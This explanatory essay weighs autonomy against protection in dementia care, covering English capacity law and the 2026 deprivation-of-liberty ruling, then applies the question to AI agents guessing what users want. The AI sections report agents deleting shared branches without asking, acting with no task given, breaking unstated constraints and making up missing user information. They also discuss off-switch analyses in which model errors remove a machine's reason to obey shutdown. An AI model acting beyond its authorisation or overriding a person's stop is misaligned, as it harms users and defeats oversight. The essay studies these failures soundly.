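The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave priority to the earlier self. In *Life's Dominion* (1993) he discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her found her remarkably happy. She painted, ate peanut-butter sandwiches and turned the pages of mystery novels in no particular order. Dworkin imagined that, years before, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness she developed after dementia set in, and he argued that doctors should respect it.

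Dworkin argued that people have two sorts of interests. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as whether a sandwich tastes good. Critical interests concern what makes a person's life good as a whole, such as loyalty or independence. He thought that someone with advanced dementia can no longer form views about her life as a whole, so her earlier views should still govern it.

Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that people who sign such documents may know little about what living with dementia is like, and might have changed their minds if they had been able to. Many people also don't live by a lifelong plan. Doctors who followed Margo's document would leave her untreated even though she enjoys her days. Dresser thought Margo's present interests should count for more than a document she no longer remembers.

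In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska questioned Dworkin's account of what people with dementia can do. She argued that people can value something without having a view of their whole life. It is enough that they think it would be a mistake to stop caring about it, or feel that their self-respect depends on it. Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can still do this, even if they need help to act on what they value. They therefore deserve respect for their present values as their own judgement, and not only concern for their comfort.

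The table applies the three views to the woman at the door on a mild night, when going out carries some risk.

| View | She once wrote, "Don't let me roam at night" | She wrote nothing, but always loved walking at night |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | A strong reason to bring her in, even if she objects | A strong reason to let her go |
| Dresser | A weak reason if being brought in would upset her | A reason to let her go if she still enjoys it |
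| Jaworska | A weak reason if getting out is something she still values | A reason to help her do it safely if she still values it |

If it is freezing and she is in her nightdress, all three would probably bring her in. She never wanted to die of cold, she would suffer now, and nothing she values about walking requires her to be out in the cold. The dispute matters most when the danger is moderate, which is also when a family has time to talk to her.

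Software tends to put earlier instructions first, as Dworkin would, whatever its designers believe. An instruction from three years ago is easy to store as a setting, and it will run every night until somebody changes it. The user's present objection has no effect unless the designer has provided a way for it to alert a person or change the setting. Jaworska's distinction between desires and values is especially hard to automate. Two women may pull equally hard at a door, one because she feels too warm and the other because she has always valued going where she likes. Someone has to talk to them, or know them well, to tell the difference.

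### What English law allows

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 comes close to soft paternalism. It presumes that everyone over 16 can make their own decisions, and an unwise decision doesn't prove otherwise. People lack capacity for a decision only if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. Carers must try to help them decide before concluding that they lack capacity. Anyone who then decides for them must act in their best interests and consider less restrictive options. The Act doesn't choose between Dworkin and Dresser, because judging best interests includes considering the person's past and present wishes, values and any relevant written statements, according to *When Protection Becomes Restriction*, a 2026 guide from the law firm Howes Percival.

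Capacity concerns a particular decision at a particular time. The woman may be unable to manage her savings but still able to decide to sit on her front step. She may also understand the risk in the afternoon but not at 2 a.m.

Under the Act, the action threshold applies only if she can't make the decision herself. If she can, nobody has the power under the Act to lock her in for her own good, however likely she is to come to harm. If she can't, a carer may restrain her only if the carer reasonably believes that this is necessary to prevent harm to her, and the restraint is in proportion to how likely and how serious the harm is. This proportionality test resembles multiplying the probability of harm by its severity. The Nuffield Council complained in 2009 that carers had little guidance on what counts as proportionate.

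Restraint under the Act includes restricting someone's movement even if they don't resist, so a locked door can count. A person, rather than the system, must hold the reasonable belief the Act requires. A daughter who programs her mother's door to lock at ten every night is deciding for hundreds of nights in advance, and on some of them her mother may be able to decide for herself. If the system sends an alert instead, whoever answers it can at least see how she is that night before making that judgement.

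### When does protection become detention?

A severe enough restriction becomes a deprivation of liberty. Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights then requires a legal procedure and gives the person a right to challenge the deprivation in court. In English care homes and hospitals, the procedure is usually an authorisation from the local council under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards. In other settings, a court has to authorise it.

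For twelve years, a simple test decided who got this protection. In Cheshire West (2014), the Supreme Court held that people who lacked capacity to decide where to live were deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. This applied even if they were happy. By 2026, about 400,000 people in England and Wales met this test, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Three members of chambers appear in a landmark Supreme Court decision* (2026).

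On 2 June 2026, the UK Supreme Court unanimously overruled *Cheshire West*, holding that the test from that 2014 case was wrong. The new ruling, *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), which lawyers call AGNI, allows Northern Ireland's health minister to revise a code of practice so that people without capacity can consent to their confinement by expressing their wishes and feelings.

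Assessors now have to look at the person's whole situation, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions, how staff impose them and for what purpose. Supervision and not being free to leave still count, but they no longer settle the question, and no other single factor does. In borderline cases, assessors can compare the arrangements with imprisonment in a cell.

*The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) quotes the judges' view that locking a care home's doors is a "fairly limited" restriction when it stops people who can't look after themselves from wandering into the street. The judges also thought that a deprivation of liberty is less likely when people live in their own homes, in line with their wishes. Restrictions there would have to be more severe to count as one, for example a combination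 of restraint, medication and seclusion.

It doesn't follow that a daughter may freely lock in a mother who lives alone. A care home has staff inside, while the mother would be by herself, and isolation is one of the factors. On nights when she is trying to get out, she is also not living there in accordance with her wishes. Kelly and colleagues point out that a private arrangement can become the state's responsibility if officials know about it. Even a restriction that falls short of a deprivation of liberty has to satisfy the Mental Capacity Act. The ruling changed who gets an independent check, but not the rules about best interests and less restrictive options.

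### Contentment as consent

The ruling also separated consent under Article 5 from legal capacity. Someone who can't weigh up where to live may still know and be able to show whether she is happy where she lives. If she accepts the arrangement, there may be no deprivation of liberty. If there is serious doubt about what she feels, nobody should infer consent.

This makes an inference about her state of mind part of the legal test. The Department of Health and Social Care, in *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), warns that compliance is not automatically consent. It tells assessors to consider earlier wishes and behaviour too, and lists attempts to leave as a possible objection. Mondaq's *DoLS Changes 2026* (2026), a guide for care providers, likewise suggests that a resident with dementia who seems content and doesn't try to leave may be consenting,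 while one who repeatedly tries to leave probably needs an authorisation.

A door sensor could therefore provide useful evidence of objection, if somebody reads its record that way. If the software labels each attempt to leave as "wandering", an assessor may mistake a protest for a symptom.

Other devices could destroy the evidence that a resident wants to leave. Suppose staff paint a door to look like a bookcase and a resident stops trying to open it. She may still want to leave but no longer know how, and her record now looks the same as a contented resident's. The judges allowed for a similar problem with sedatives, which can suppress objections, and they inferred tacit consent only where the person had a realistic opportunity to object. By that reasoning, if the resident can't find the door, an assessor should disregard the fact that she hasn't tried to leave.

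The same caution applies to software that claims to read emotions from a face. A smile at breakfast shows that a person is enjoying breakfast. Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* (2026) reports that a judge found a young man known as AR could express preferences and emotions, but that this didn't show he understood his living arrangements well enough to consent to them.

The Care Quality Commission's *CQC statement on the Supreme Court's judgment on deprivation of liberty* (2026) says that the consent a person shows by being content with a home doesn't cover care and treatment, so a resident who likes her care home hasn't agreed to wear a tracker just by being happy there.

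### The first cases

Lower courts have since applied the ruling to particular people. The table uses accounts from Weightmans' *Picking Up The Pieces* (2026), Solicitors Journal's *Re BM (Deprivation of Liberty)* (2026) and Mills & Reeve's *Post-AGNI Decision* (2026).

| Person | Main restrictions | Response to the placement | Deprivation of liberty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, a young woman in supported living | Locked outer doors, no going out without a carer | Had told different people different things | Yes |
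| Mustafa, 15, at a residential school | Constant supervision, physical restraint every nine or ten days on average | Likes living there | No |
| AR, 25, in supported living | Constant supervision, locked outer doors, cameras | Shows feelings, but his understanding is unclear | No |
| BM, 16, living alone with staff | At least three staff at all times, locked doors and windows | Seeks out his carers and returns willingly from family visits | No |
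| PK and MK, 18, twins in a shared placement | One-to-one supervision, locked doors, movement sensors for seizures | Don't appear to object | No |

All these people are much younger than the woman at the door, and their conditions differ from hers, so the cases are only a rough guide. But they show how much depends on judgement. P and AR lived under broadly similar restrictions, yet only P's placement counted as a deprivation of liberty. P's judge focused on whether she consented, which the evidence was too confused to establish. AR's judge found that his arrangements didn't amount to confinement, so his inability to consent made no difference. Weightmans suggest that the reasoning in P's case still looks much like the old test.

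For PK and MK, the movement sensors were part of a package that kept them safe and let them live together, and this purpose counted in the package's favour. But purpose is a risky guide for judging devices, because almost every maker of a lock or alarm can call it protective. Purpose explains why somebody installed a device, but an assessor still has to find out how it affects the person.

*Experiencing the 'necessary element' of coercion* (Mental Capacity Law and Policy, 2026) describes a case closer to the woman's situation, *TW v Worcestershire County Council*. A very experienced assessor had concluded that TW, a care-home resident, was not deprived of her liberty. But the assessor hadn't been able to engage with TW, and a council social worker thought the assessment was therefore incomplete. TW had repeatedly expressed objections to the home, more to people from outside it than to the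 staff who looked after her each day. A system that learned about TW from daily care records might have missed most of her objections.

The judge placed the new cases along a spectrum, from people happy in their placements to people who strongly object, with occasional or changeable objections in between. Many people with dementia would fall in the middle. The Department advises referring someone who wavers between contentment and objection for a formal decision. A system could help by recording how often and at what times of day the person tries to leave, since an assessor who visits once, on a good morning, may see no objection.

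Most of these judgments depend on their particular facts and set no precedent, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Post-AGNI case tracker* (2026). Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Deprivation of liberty in hospital after AGNI* (2026) discusses the case with the first detailed ruling on hospital treatment, which came only in November.

### Who checks now?

The old test gave hundreds of thousands of people, including many who were happy, a legal claim to an outside check. Its defenders thought these people should be included because someone who depends on her carers may seem happy when she isn't. Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society, the three charities that intervened in the case, called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation" (Local Government Lawyer, *Government issues interim guidance on Supreme Court judgment on deprivations of liberty*,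 2026). They fear that abuse and neglect will more easily go unnoticed (New Law Journal, 2026). In *The Discipline of Reasons*, Wells (2026) suggests that the judges arguably allowed a breach of Magna Carta's rule that nobody may be detained except by law.

The judges answered that wanting regular reviews does not justify broadening the meaning of detention. They added that assessments can themselves intrude on people's lives, and that people in care have other protections. Both sides could be right, since a review may be valuable even if the person isn't detained. In that case, Parliament should provide it another way. AR's judge wanted meaningful alternative safeguards and welcomed the council's appointment of an independent advocate.

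Reform has been slow. The government announced in *Improved safeguarding and protections for vulnerable people* that it would consult in 2026 on a replacement system, the Liberty Protection Safeguards. After the ruling, the British Geriatrics Society's *Commentary on the 2026 Supreme Court decision to redefine deprivation of liberty* (2026) urged the government to move quickly. The health department also promised further guidance with worked cases, but this had not appeared when Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) came out in September. Meanwhile, a care home that installs a lock or an alarm could arrange its own outside check, for example by having an advocate talk to the resident every few months without staff present.

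### Deciding with support

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further than English law. It recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and obliges states to provide the support they need to exercise it. In 2014, the UN committee that monitors the Convention concluded that states should replace substitute decision-making, in which one person decides for another, with supported decision-making. If serious efforts fail to establish what someone wants, the committee says decisions should follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of the person's best interests.

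If a woman has always said that she would rather fall than sit indoors, a carer applying a best-interests test must consider this but may still decide that safety comes first. Under the committee's test, the carer has to work out what she would choose, and her known attitude to falls would weigh heavily.

Several governments reject the committee's reading. Australia, for example, declared when it ratified the Convention that it understood the treaty to allow substituted decisions as a last resort, with safeguards. In practice, the committee's reading can also hide who made a decision. If the woman is shouting to be let out into the frost and her daughter brings her in, someone has decided against her present will, even if it may be accurate to call that an interpretation of her deeper will. The committee's approach works best before that point, when a supporter can sit with her by day, show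 her the tracker, explain what it does in words she follows, and help her say what bothers her about it.

The AGNI ruling also gives weight to the wishes of people who lack capacity, but with an odd result. The woman may lose the outside check if she seems content in a care home, and is more likely to get it if she objects, because her objection counts as evidence of detention. Objecting doesn't by itself mean she can leave, and the council may still authorise the home to keep her there.

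### Alarms as restraints, and a right to take risks

American rules consider a device's effect on the person. Federal guidance for nursing home inspectors treats a position-change alarm, such as a pressure pad on a bed or chair, as a possible physical restraint. If a resident is afraid to move because the alarm will go off, the pad restricts her much as a strap would. The guidance excludes door alarms from this category, although a loud one could frighten her in the same way.

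This is a good test for designers because they can observe the result. If a woman shifts in her chair forty times an hour without the alarm and ten times with it, the alarm may be keeping her still, whatever its maker intended. An alert that only staff can hear avoids some of this effect, unless staff come and tell her to sit down each time.

Australia has put something like Perske's idea into law. Under the Aged Care Act 2024, which took effect in November 2025, older people in government-funded care have a right to take personal risks, including for the sake of their quality of life, social participation and intimate relationships. They can't enforce this right directly in court, but it changes what a provider has to explain. A home that stops a man from walking to the shops can no longer justify this just by saying that the walk is risky. The right also depends on the man making a real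 choice, so the home still has to find out whether he wants to go and understands the dangers of the road.

### Choosing devices in advance

Someone recently diagnosed with dementia can usually still say which devices she would accept. Asking her early seems a good way to reduce later guesswork, and it gives her a say before others start to speak for her.

For *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, Löbe and Petersen (2025) interviewed 12 people with dementia and 15 family carers in Germany, and showed them comic strips about a GPS bracelet, a device that helps with dressing, and cameras that detect negative emotions. People generally thought that such technology could make them safer and more independent, but they worried about privacy and being patronised. Their views varied greatly with the device and its purpose, so a family could learn very little from a general "yes"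 to technology written soon after diagnosis.

Ten of the 12 people with dementia were at an early stage, so their views are more relevant to choices made in advance than to later stages. But people could qualify for the study with any MMSE score below 28 out of 30, well above the usual cut-off of about 24, so some participants may not have had dementia. They were also judging comic-strip drawings, which can't show how uncomfortable a bracelet might be to wear.

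Under the Mental Capacity Act, an advance decision is binding only if it refuses medical treatment. Carers must consider a written statement about a tracker or a lock, but other considerations may outweigh it. This rule seems about right for permissions, since a woman who agreed to a locked door at 70 couldn't know how it would feel to pull at it at 78. It is less satisfactory for refusals. If she wrote that she would rather get lost than have her daughter follow her on a map, that trade-off was hers to make, and her daughter should need a strong reason to set her decision aside.

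Advance choices also become outdated. Suppose that each year 15 per cent of the people who still accept a tracker change their minds. After four years, only about 52 per cent of the original group would still agree to it, although all the signed forms would still record consent. The devices change too. If a woman agreed to wear a bracelet that showed her location during emergencies, her consent doesn't cover an update that lets her son see every journey.

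A statement of reasons would stay useful longer than a list of products because it can guide a choice between devices that don't exist yet. An example is "Strangers may look for me if I'm lost, but I don't want the family watching where I go." She could also try a bracelet for a month before deciding, and review her choices each year while she is able. The Department of Health and Social Care warns assessors that people may hide their wishes because they feel pressure or don't want to be a burden, so part of the conversation should take place without the relatives who will receive the alerts.

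It may be most useful for her to write down how others should recognise that she has changed her mind. She might ask them to stop putting the bracelet on her if she has pulled it off three days in a row, and to let her sit on the step on a mild night if she seems calm. If she also agreed to a lock but now beats on the door, somebody should open it and go out with her.

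## What do these findings imply for AI assistants that guess what users want?

A woman who asks her family to open the door if she beats on it is relying on people who know her, but an AI assistant may have only one vague sentence to go on. Many assistants are now agents, language models that can use tools to run commands, change files or send messages. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user told an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program, and there may be copies on the user's own computer and on a server shared with a team. The agent picked out branches on the shared server whose names fitted a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

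The agent inferred an intention and acted on it without asking. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* acknowledges that agents with less human oversight have more room to misread what users want. More capable models can still do more than they are authorised to do. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

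### Do agents ask when they should?

Researchers test whether an agent asks for missing information by removing some from a task. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with 48 computer tasks, leaving out the goal, the context or the constraints, or making them vague. It tested five models, each in four harnesses (the programs that give a model tools and manage what it sees). The table gives results for complete instructions and for instructions with one kind of information missing.

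| What was missing | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both | Did both, if questions had been answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the agents weren't told the goal, they usually failed to finish, which a user would notice. When they weren't told the constraints, they finished as often as ever but nearly always broke one. The user would receive a finished job and might never learn that the agent had, for example, opened files it should have left alone.

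The last column assumes that an agent that asked a question would then have done as well as one with complete instructions. Asking would have helped most when the goal was missing, but it would hardly have helped with missing constraints, because the agents seldom asked about them. An agent can more easily detect that it hasn't been told what to produce than that it hasn't been told about a rule.

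When information was unclear or missing, agents asked for clarification in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent of runs in three of the harnesses and 26.6 per cent in the fourth, although the models were the same. The harness, which is the software around the model, therefore partly determines how often an agent asks. This supports the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's autonomy deliberately.

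Some agents act even when they have no task description. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) describes a test that replaced the description with "xxxx" and let models either act or ask. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, acted in 81 per cent of its responses in a simulated household, 37 per cent in a simulated science laboratory and 95 per cent in a simulated online shop. The model could still see its earlier steps, so it may sometimes have worked out the task from them. But in some responses, models acknowledged that the task was missing and went ahead anyway.

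The threshold rule requires an agent to be surer of its guess when a mistake would do more harm. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 69 kinds of maintenance task, including deleting old branches. The researchers varied how clearly the instruction named the action and its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or affect a shared system. The agents acted almost as often when the stakes were higher. In between 56 and 68 per cent of runs, the agent changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary, though the paper's introduction gives this as a share of only the runs in which the agent acted. The researchers had turned off permission requests, so nobody could stop a bad command.

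Getting agents to ask more questions isn't enough if they ask the wrong ones. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 516 everyday tasks, such as returning a shirt when the user has bought several. The agent had to find out what the user meant, report that a request was impossible, or get approval. Another language model played the user. The best agent succeeded on 48.6 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8 per cent, compared with 78.1 per cent when it had all the user's information from the start. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the lower one also required it to have asked every necessary question.

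When the agents completed a task, they asked all the necessary questions and few others. When they failed, they asked only 37 to 40 per cent of the necessary questions, and more than half of the questions they asked were unnecessary. Sometimes an agent noticed that information was missing and made it up.

According to Li, Wu and Meng (2026) in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, knowing when to ask and knowing what to ask are separate skills. They found that models given only written instructions to clarify either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. Models also make different mistakes. In *LHAW* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked for too much clarification in 38 per cent of the trials in which it asked anything, while Google's Gemini models asked for too little in 31 per cent. The most common fault across models was packing several questions into one.

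Training a model to ask better questions can reduce the burden on users. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to prefer questions that affect the task and that the user can answer. It helped agents solve about as many programming problems as GPT-5 did, while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Like most of these tests, this one used a simulated user, which doesn't get tired of answering.

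Agents may ask more often in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). Another 13 per cent of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not have stopped at the right moments.

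### Do people accept help they didn't ask for?

JetBrains, which makes programming software, gave 15 professional developers an assistant that offered to improve their code without being asked. The developers used it in their own work for five days, and it made 229 offers. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records which offers they opened.

| When the assistant made the offer | Number of offers | Opened | Dismissed |
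|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer had committed a finished piece of work | 155 | 52% | – |
| After an unclear request | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer had turned down an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

The assistant did better when it waited for a natural break than when it offered help right after a developer turned down an edit. Turning down an edit may suggest that the developer needs a better one, but the developer has also just said no, and one participant compared these offers to advertising.

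Overall, the developers opened just under half of the offers, but they didn't necessarily accept the advice. Only 27 per cent of participants rated the suggestions as reliable, although 66 per cent said the assistant helped them finish tasks faster. Use fell from 18 computers to 8 by the fifth day, so the later results may come mostly from people who liked the assistant.

Writers in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) set up their own assistants in advance. The assistants intervened 1,100 times, and writers who already knew what to write next ignored them. Some writers limited how often they let the AI write for them because they were afraid of relying on it too much.

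Simulated users may accept proposals more readily than real people do. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a language model playing the user accepted 72 per cent of the proposals from an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude and rejected 8 per cent. In most other cases, the simulated user looked for more information first, for example by opening the email that had prompted the proposal, which suggests that the assistant had made the proposal too early. An assistant tuned on such users might interrupt real people too often.

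### When approval becomes a habit

Asking permission before every action may be less safe than it seems, because people who have to approve command after command can stop paying attention, a problem called approval fatigue. Claude Code asked permission before every action by default until August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 per cent of its permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users were careless, since most commands are harmless.

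Anthropic commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding project in a test environment. At some point, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. A classifier, a separate model that checks commands before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught only 6 commands that the classifier missed, so adding their decisions to the classifier's would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

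If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a user who caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones would have to answer about 7,400 requests for each one she stopped. The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This resembles what happened when students got too many false alarms, though here nearly all the alarms are false by design, because the system asks about every command.

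Anthropic had a stake in this result, because it was making the classifier's "auto mode" the default. The testers also had less reason to be careful than engineers working on their own company's code. Anthropic also reports that, among real sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and flagged sessions aren't typical, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

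The classifier also misjudges what users intend. In an earlier test, it wrongly blocked only 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real commands, but it missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed change to a program doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The Electric Elves made the same kind of mistake when they treated permission for one decision as permission for others.

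People look more carefully at some questions than at others. Claude Code's users reject 3 per cent of individual permission requests but 39 per cent of the plans it proposes. They may reject many plans because they prefer a different approach, not because the plans are dangerous. Still, an engineer can judge a plan by whether it matches what she wants done, but she may not be able to tell whether a long line of code in a permission request is safe. One question about a plan can also replace dozens of questions about single steps.

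Users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns. Experienced users rely less on approving actions in advance and more on stopping the agent when they object, which protects them only if they are watching. Anthropic therefore argues that governments shouldn't require a person to approve every action. The experiment with testers supports that argument, but the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence because experienced users may attempt harder tasks.

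### The off-switch game

If people approve almost everything, it may be unclear what a machine gains by asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) analyses when asking helps. Its model is an assistance game, in which a machine tries to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what that is. The machine can carry out an action it is considering, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

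Suppose the agent estimates a 60 per cent chance that the engineer wants it to delete the shared branches. Deleting them is worth 10 points to her if she wants this and −10 if she doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent deletes them at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If it asks first and she always chooses well, she approves the deletion when it is worth 10 and stops it otherwise, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10, or 6, which is 4 points more than deleting at once.

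If an action has unknown utility U to a person who always chooses well, asking her first gives an expected utility equal to the average of max(U, 0). Without asking, the machine can get only the larger of the average of U and 0, which is never more. Uncertainty about U therefore gives a machine designed to help such a person a reason to leave the off switch alone. If the agent were certain that she wanted the branches deleted, it would expect to gain nothing by asking.

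The gain shrinks when the person makes mistakes. Let p be the probability that she wants the action, G its benefit if she does and L its harm if she doesn't. Let c be the chance that she stops an unwanted action, and r the chance that she stops a wanted one. Then:

gain from asking = (1 − p) × c × L − p × r × G

The table keeps p at 0.6 and both G and L at 10, and leaves out the nuisance of answering.

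| How the person decides | Value of asking | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses well | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Says yes automatically 30 per cent of the time, otherwise chooses well | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| Is wrong one time in five, either way | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Stops 13.6 per cent of unwanted actions and no wanted ones | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Says yes to everything | 2.0 | 0 |
| Answers at random | 1.0 | −1.0 |

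Asking is less useful when a person tends to say yes, but it can be worse than acting without asking only if she sometimes rejects actions she wants. When G and L are equal and she is equally likely to make either kind of mistake, the machine gains by asking only if she errs less often than it would. A machine that is 95 per cent sure would therefore overrule someone who is right nine times in ten, even if its confidence was unjustified.

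Designers of assistive technology often have good reason to expect users to err. A machine built on that assumption might ignore a woman with dementia when she tells it to stop, because it estimates that she answers at random. But she may have meant it, and the machine may be wrong about both her wishes and her competence. This supports Miller and colleagues' rule against shutting out the client's input. Designers can let the machine's estimate of her reliability affect how often it asks her questions, but that estimate shouldn't disable the stop button.

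*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a related problem, in which a person gives a robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken, and the robot infers her preferences from all of them. If the robot has the right model of her, it can serve her better by sometimes disobeying than by following every order. For instance, if an engineer who has always kept recent work orders the deletion of every branch whose name starts with "test", forgetting one from yesterday, an assistant could serve her better by keeping that branch.

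If the model leaves out something she cares about, however, the robot may disobey her when she is right. Milli and colleagues found that including considerations that turn out not to matter is safer than omitting ones that do. They also suggest checking whether the robot obeys early orders, when it knows little about the person, because disobedience at that stage is a sign that its model is wrong. They favour robots that err on the side of obedience. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) similarly shows that a programmer's mistake in the machine's model of what people value can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command.

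### Widening the user's options

An assistant can also help someone by increasing what they can do, without guessing what they want. Researchers call this empowerment and measure it by how much a person's actions can influence what happens next. The agent given the vague request about branches could list the old ones, with each owner and the date of the last change, and leave the deleting to the engineer. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained assistants to increase a simulated partner's influence and tested them in simple computer games.

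Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a programming assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their assistant learns to write code that is predictable from what the person has already written, and to stop where the program could go in several directions, leaving that decision to the person. In a study of 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a conventional one 78 per cent of the time. It made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, and participants accepted them at a 31 per cent higher rate.

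The approach fits Horvitz's principle of doing less, and it keeps a wheelchair from steering a man towards a room when he wants to look at a photograph in the hall. But more options aren't always better. A woman with dementia may find it easier to dress if somebody lays out two blouses than if she faces a full wardrobe. An assistant also has to decide whose options count. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) reports simulations in which an assistant that increased one person's influence reduced another's.

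### Does AI help make people less able?

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Students practised mathematics with only their books and notes, with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version that gave hints that teachers had helped prepare. They then took an exam without AI.

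| Help during practice | Practice score compared with books alone | Exam score compared with books alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Correct answers during practice therefore hid weaker learning, and correct prompts at a washbasin could do the same. The hints prevented most of the harm, but even a very large improvement during practice didn't carry over to the exam.

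Adults can also learn less when an AI assistant helps them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study published by Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with programming tools that were new to them. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for those who couldn't. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who had it write the code, but the developers chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

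AI help can also improve learning. Kestin, Miller and colleagues reported in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) that physics students at Harvard learned more than twice as much with a carefully designed AI tutor as in a class built around discussion and exercises. The tutor led students through a problem one step at a time. The amount and kind of help seem to matter more than whether a machine provides it.

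These experiments concern people learning something new, so they are closer to the teaching studies of prompting than to excess disability. The nearest evidence on losing an existing skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres adopted AI and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study had no control group, and differences between the earlier and later patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall.

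If AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have lacked practice, like the woman whom staff dressed every morning. They may also have developed prompt dependence by getting used to waiting for a mark on the screen. How quickly they recovered without the AI would help distinguish the two explanations, as it does when someone stops getting help with dressing.

In a nursing home, it is usually the staff who decide to take over dressing a resident. An engineer decides for herself to let an agent write her code, and she may reasonably give up a skill she doesn't value. But she may not notice what she is losing, and she may need the skill to supervise the agent. In Shen and Tamkin's quiz, the AI group fell furthest behind on questions about finding and fixing errors. An engineer who can no longer spot a bad command makes more mistakes when the agent asks for approval, so asking her is less useful.

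### Where the comparison fails

Most users of AI assistants can read a question, answer it and complain about the result, so an agent has less excuse for acting on a guess than a system that prompts someone with severe dementia. But users can't answer when they're away. By January 2026, Claude Code's longest uninterrupted stretches of work had reached over 45 minutes, and some companies run agents overnight. On Anthropic's service for developers, a person was involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones. An engineer who is asleep won't answer a question, just as a man who hasn't understood it may not, so the agent needs a plan for what to do when she doesn't reply, as the Electric Elves did.

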